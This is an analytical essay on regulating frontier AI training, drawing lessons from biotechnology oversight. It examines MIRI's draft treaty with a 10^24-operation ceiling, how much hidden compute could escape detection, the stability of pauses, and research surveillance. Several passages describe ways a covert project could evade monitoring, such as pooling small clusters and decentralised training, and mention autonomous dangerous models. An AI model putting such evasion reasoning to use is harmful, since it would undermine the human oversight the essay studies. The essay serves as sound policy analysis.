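In December 2022 a building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with around a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The company behind it had been selling test kits. No federal rule required a private laboratory to register if it neither took public money nor kept select agents. The company did need a local licence, but nobody had noticed that it didn't have one. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no select agents among the labelled containers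 but didn't test the contents, and a congressional committee later criticised it for that.

Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offences related to selling the kits and with lying to investigators. Officials therefore found the laboratory through building rules and prosecuted him because of product rules, and the biosafety rules contributed to neither. He Jiankui was also convicted under a general law, which banned unlicensed medical practice. A government trying to stop a secret AI project might likewise have to rely on fire inspections, customs declarations or electricity contracts.

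### From germs to chips

Each kind of biotechnology rule has a rough counterpart in AI.

| What the law acts on | In biotechnology | In AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | NIH Guidelines, the 2026 American policies | Research grants, government contracts | Badly, because frontier developers pay for their own training |
| Place | Cambridge ordinance | Data-centre sites | Well for large sites |
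| Material | Select-agent rules | AI chips | Very well for new data-centre chips, badly for model weights |
| Supplier | Screening of DNA orders | Chip sellers and cloud providers | Well for large purchases and rentals |
| Activity | German laboratory permits | Licences to train | About equally, since both depend on people applying |
| Product | Approval before sale | Approval before release | Well for models on a company's servers, badly for open weights |

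American biologists at universities depend on federal grants, so grant conditions cover much of the research. Almost none of the money behind frontier AI models comes from grants, but the government could set conditions on what it buys. Hopkins recommends federal purchasing as a way to spread DNA screening, and an agency could similarly refuse to buy from AI developers that break a training limit. But a developer with enough other customers could do without the contract more easily than most university biologists could do without grants.

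Chips are in some ways easier to control than pathogens. Bacteria multiply, and anthrax occurs naturally in soil, whereas very few factories can make an H100. Model weights, however, are easy to copy and take no special skill to run, while someone who has obtained a dangerous pathogen still needs equipment and experience to handle it, and a mistake could make them ill. A law that forbade possessing particular weights would therefore be much harder to enforce than the select-agent rules.

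A DNA company can read the sequence it is about to make, whereas a cloud provider mostly sees how much computing a customer uses. The provider doesn't need a list of dangerous items to enforce a size limit, but a DNA company needs one to screen orders. Gammack notes that such lists become less reliable as AI designs sequences that resemble nothing on them.

A laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer, much like a developer with its own chips, doesn't need a supplier to approve each job. The November 2026 policy requires a control inside the machine, which is what advocates of on-chip metering want for AI. Neither measure would cover machines people already own.

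The most important difference is how much equipment dangerous work needs. The Reedley laboratory fitted in a warehouse, and its operator hid it until someone noticed a hose. A biology laboratory's size is also a poor guide to its danger, because a single flask of the wrong organism may be enough to cause serious harm. A government that can't find every small biology laboratory could still find a data centre big enough to train a frontier model. Supporters of restricting AI worry mainly about the largest models, so restrictions could miss small projects and still address their main concern, as long as the danger depends on scale.

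That advantage shrinks as methods improve, because projects as easy to overlook as the 300 chips in an office basement can then do more. If a single copy of a small model could ever cause a catastrophe, AI would be harder to regulate than biology, since the work would be just as easy to hide and would take less skill. Premise 5 would then be close to true. Biotechnology rules, however, have mostly dealt with dangers such as accidents and careless research, where a rule that covers most laboratories prevents most of the harm.

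### People who draw on the comparison

Supporters of slowing AI often cite biotechnology to show that people can hold a technology back. Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists the recombinant DNA moratorium among cases where people chose to delay or limit a technology despite its value. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) gives human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research as examples of work that society had paused.

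These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker precedents for a binding ban than they seem. Berg and his colleagues asked for a voluntary delay, which lasted less than a year for most experiments. The American pause on gain-of-function research, from 2014 to 2017, applied only to federal funding. Cloning and embryo editing are closer precedents because many countries prohibit them outright. But few companies expected to make much money from either, whereas giving up frontier AI may cost a developer billions of dollars.

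In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same history to argue against broad bans. He considered the Asilomar guidelines a success and wanted similar ones for other powerful technologies, including AI. He argued that giving up whole fields would deprive people of the benefits and push the research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. The horsepox and Reedley cases show that risky work can happen without regulators' knowledge. But a ban didn't drive either project into hiding, and a frontier training run would be far harder to hide than a biology laboratory.

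Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that the Asilomar approach worked because scientists at public institutions acted early, and that it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists have dominated AI for years. But his warning applies mainly to scientists who regulate themselves. The Cambridge council's ordinance bound both Harvard and Biogen, so the council didn't have to rely on their goodwill.

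## Bans on large training runs and how much hidden work they can tolerate

Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that continues despite the restriction. A government restricts an activity by making it rarer, smaller or slower, and eliminates it only if leakage falls to zero, which very few laws achieve. Under Premise 5, a restriction fails unless it eliminates the activity. That is wrong for most of the aims a restriction on AI might have, though it is nearly right if the aim is to ensure that nobody ever trains a particular kind of system.

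The size of the leak also depends on whether it is measured by compute or by number of runs. Suppose ten companies each planned a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations stopped all ten. If a hundred hidden groups then each trained a model just over the limit, they would use about 2% of the compute the companies had planned to use, but carry out ten times as many runs.

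### How much leakage each aim allows

A government that wants to slow the leading companies, perhaps to gain time to write other laws, can tolerate a lot of hidden training. Those companies can't hide their data centres, and a few start-ups with 300 chips each won't overtake them during a pause of a year or two. Over a longer pause, better training methods would let the start-ups catch up.

For a state trying to stay ahead of a rival, the important measure is the ratio of its compute to the rival's. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in building AI infrastructure. Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute but perhaps a third of China's. On that estimate, smuggling has cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute by a third, which is a serious loss, though the United States is still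 well ahead.

Other supporters of restriction want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty says that if anyone builds ASI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. For people who believe this, one successful hidden project would be as bad as having no restriction. They need to know the largest amount of compute anyone could use undetected, which a percentage doesn't tell them.

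### A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations

MIRI has also produced the strictest detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is another proposal to block training runs above agreed limits. The MIRI draft sets these limits:

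| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

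The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low by current standards. OpenAI used about five times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120B, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the limit. Companies could keep running those models. The public could also keep using the open-weight ones, because the authors accept that stopping them isn't feasible. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute over time.

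Governments would also have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a facility open to inspectors. Companies could still own their chips, but a start-up with 300 in its basement would probably have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The limit on cluster size reinforces the limit on training, because small clusters take a long time to reach the training limit. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which they call realistic but optimistic. The table also includes a slower rate of 4 × 10¹⁴, closer to what Meta achieved.

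| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ at the authors' speed | Time at the slower speed | When the authors expect registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 9 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 79 years | Never |

The authorities would register each size of cluster at about the time it could first reach the ceiling. For the smallest clusters, registration would run well past the treaty's own 120-day deadline, so even these authors expect some leakage. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and say finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult.

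The draft's inspection rules are a weak point because a surprise visit to a suspected site needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum. If a country broke the rules openly, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

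### Gaming cards, Macs and the technical body

The draft covers any chips that people could use to train or run AI, once enough of them are together, with no separate category for consumer hardware. By the official score, it takes 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards to exceed the speed of 16 H100s, so a single card is far below that limit. One card would need more than three years to perform 10²² operations and more than 300 years to reach the ceiling. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which would cover an order for three of these cards.

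Some of the definitions would have odd results. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, so a gaming tournament with 38 RTX 5090s in a hall would qualify on a literal reading. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each would exceed the 1,280 GB memory limit if Apple's shared memory counts as "accelerator memory." The authors leave that sort of detail for an annex.

Chips also count as one cluster if their owners network them to work on the same job. This would probably cover a pool like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, even though most of its contributors had only one or two cards. That run used 3.1 × 10²² operations, enough to require inspectors at the training facility, but it had no such facility. The draft also restricts research on decentralised training that would let people develop ASI outside monitored sites.

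A Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's staff of experts, would settle many of these questions. It would maintain the list of approved training methods, decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor, and choose how to check what owners do with their chips. It could also change the limits on training and on the size of unregistered clusters. In an emergency, its director could lower these limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree to the change. The proposal mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit for clusters. A hobbyist's lawful set of gaming cards could therefore become unlawful overnight.

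### One percent of the world's chips

On Epoch AI's count, the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Suppose a worldwide ban reached 99% of them. The remaining 1% would be 157,000 H100-equivalents. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, their output over a year would be

157,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is four times Grok 4's training compute and 2,000 times the ceiling in the draft treaty. A small percentage of the world's chips can supply this much because even the largest training runs use only a small part of the stock. About 40,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the stock, could match Grok 4's training compute in a year.

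The calculation assumes somebody pools all the missing chips without loss. If the chips belonged to separate owners with 16 H100-equivalents each, there would be about 9,800 clusters. Each could perform 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of the ceiling.

Joining the clusters would waste much of their work. At the sixfold loss that Epoch AI's DiLoCo figures imply for 10,000 copies, a year of the pool's work would be equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, still far above the ceiling. Slow connections and unreliable machines would reduce this further, but organising the owners would be the larger obstacle. Thousands of them would have to give up other uses of their chips for a year to train one illegal model, and any of them could report the project.

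A much smaller number of unmonitored chips could do more harm if they were all in one place. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.006% of the world's stock, yet it could pass the ceiling in a month and perform more than twice as many operations in a year as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans to track only new chips. They argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total becomes.

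### How long others have to respond

A hidden project does less damage if other countries discover it while they can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long they would have. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and not part of MIRI, but takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that, like MIRI, wants to delay superintelligence.

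The model starts with a leading country and a follower six months behind. In each month,

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The last term represents ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops alone, this term shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up.

Gan then supposes that both countries pause development but keep adding chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. With more compute, a follower that secretly resumes development can catch up faster. After a 24-month pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The less time the leader has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8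 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it wouldn't be worth signing if monitoring cost twice as much.

Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrations, but they suggest that a long pause is much harder to sustain than a short one. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China pause for five years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. Their draft partly addresses Gan's problem by allowing the Executive Council to limit how many chips the world makes each year. Slower growth in compute would leave more time to respond.

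The cost of monitoring is also uncertain. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature, so verification would at first depend on inspectors with constant access to data centres. Gan counts the money this would cost but leaves out the risk that the openness that proves a country is complying can also expose its military secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this risk the main reason arms control is rare.

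### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that would make a regime like this one harder or impossible to set up, and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
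| Training limits | | Distributed training improves, or research restrictions fail | Methods keep improving, or a new approach needs far less compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics changes | |

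Most of the political obstacles are in the first column, and all the dangerous models are in the last. A later government can reverse its policy on inspections, but it can't make people forget a training method. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and the weights of the largest open-weight models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive.

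Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch the small clusters that could run it, as well as limit training. Barnett counts models that could do much of the work of AI research as catastrophically dangerous, since they might quickly lead to something worse.

Barnett can't say when it will be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and a model's abilities aren't known until its developer trains it. He therefore wants governments to prepare now by tracking AI chips, keeping their production concentrated, and encouraging small users to rent chips instead of buying them. These steps wouldn't halt AI development, and he expects them to cost relatively little. They would also help a government that only wanted to slow or supervise it.

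### Surveillance and bans on research

The main objection to a strict ban is that enforcement would require intrusive surveillance and limits on what people may study. Robin Hanson makes a version of this objection when he warns that rules on specialised chips would soon have to cover other machines. The treaty's drafters agree with much of this. They say that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if methods keep improving, that governments might not be able to monitor them, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable anyway.

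By their reasoning, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest safe unregistered cluster shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to a single RTX 5090 after three years and four months. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the limit would have to reach a single RTX 5090 in two years.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research that produces better methods. The hardware limit alone wouldn't do this, because many of the techniques in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s and the treaty would let anyone keep 16 without registering them. If a research ban slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take about nine years to fall to one gaming card. That would gain more than five years, but not the decades that Scher and colleagues think may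 be necessary.

A research ban needs its own surveillance, directed at people rather than machines. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis go further in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) and list monitoring AI researchers' computers as a possible measure. They hope to exempt consumer computers, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could still offer their existing models but would have to stop research on more capable ones.

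The number of people affected depends on where governments draw the line. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Monitoring a few hundred specialists would resemble what governments already do with nuclear scientists. But it would do little to stop a small group from working on a new approach with ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues admit would be hard to detect. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face the hardest constitutional test of any measure in the treaty.

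Supporters reply that acting early keeps enforcement lighter, and they are largely right about hardware. The ownership and manufacture of AI chips are still concentrated, and Barnett judged in August 2026 that no existing model was catastrophically dangerous. While that remains true, a government can focus on large data centres and leave home computers alone, though each year of delay makes this harder.

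The reply is weaker on research, because interviews and publication limits would have to start at the beginning. It also gives no way to tell when action would be too early. If no one can recognise the point of no return, the same argument would have supported a ban five years ago and would support one even if the danger turned out to be small. Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by saying the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

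The longer a ban lasts, the more intrusive it has to be. If methods improved no faster than threefold a year, a two-year pause could leave research unrestricted and still exempt anyone with up to four RTX 5090s. Barnett is less optimistic and thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some limits on research. For a halt lasting decades, those limits would have to keep working throughout, in every country with capable researchers.
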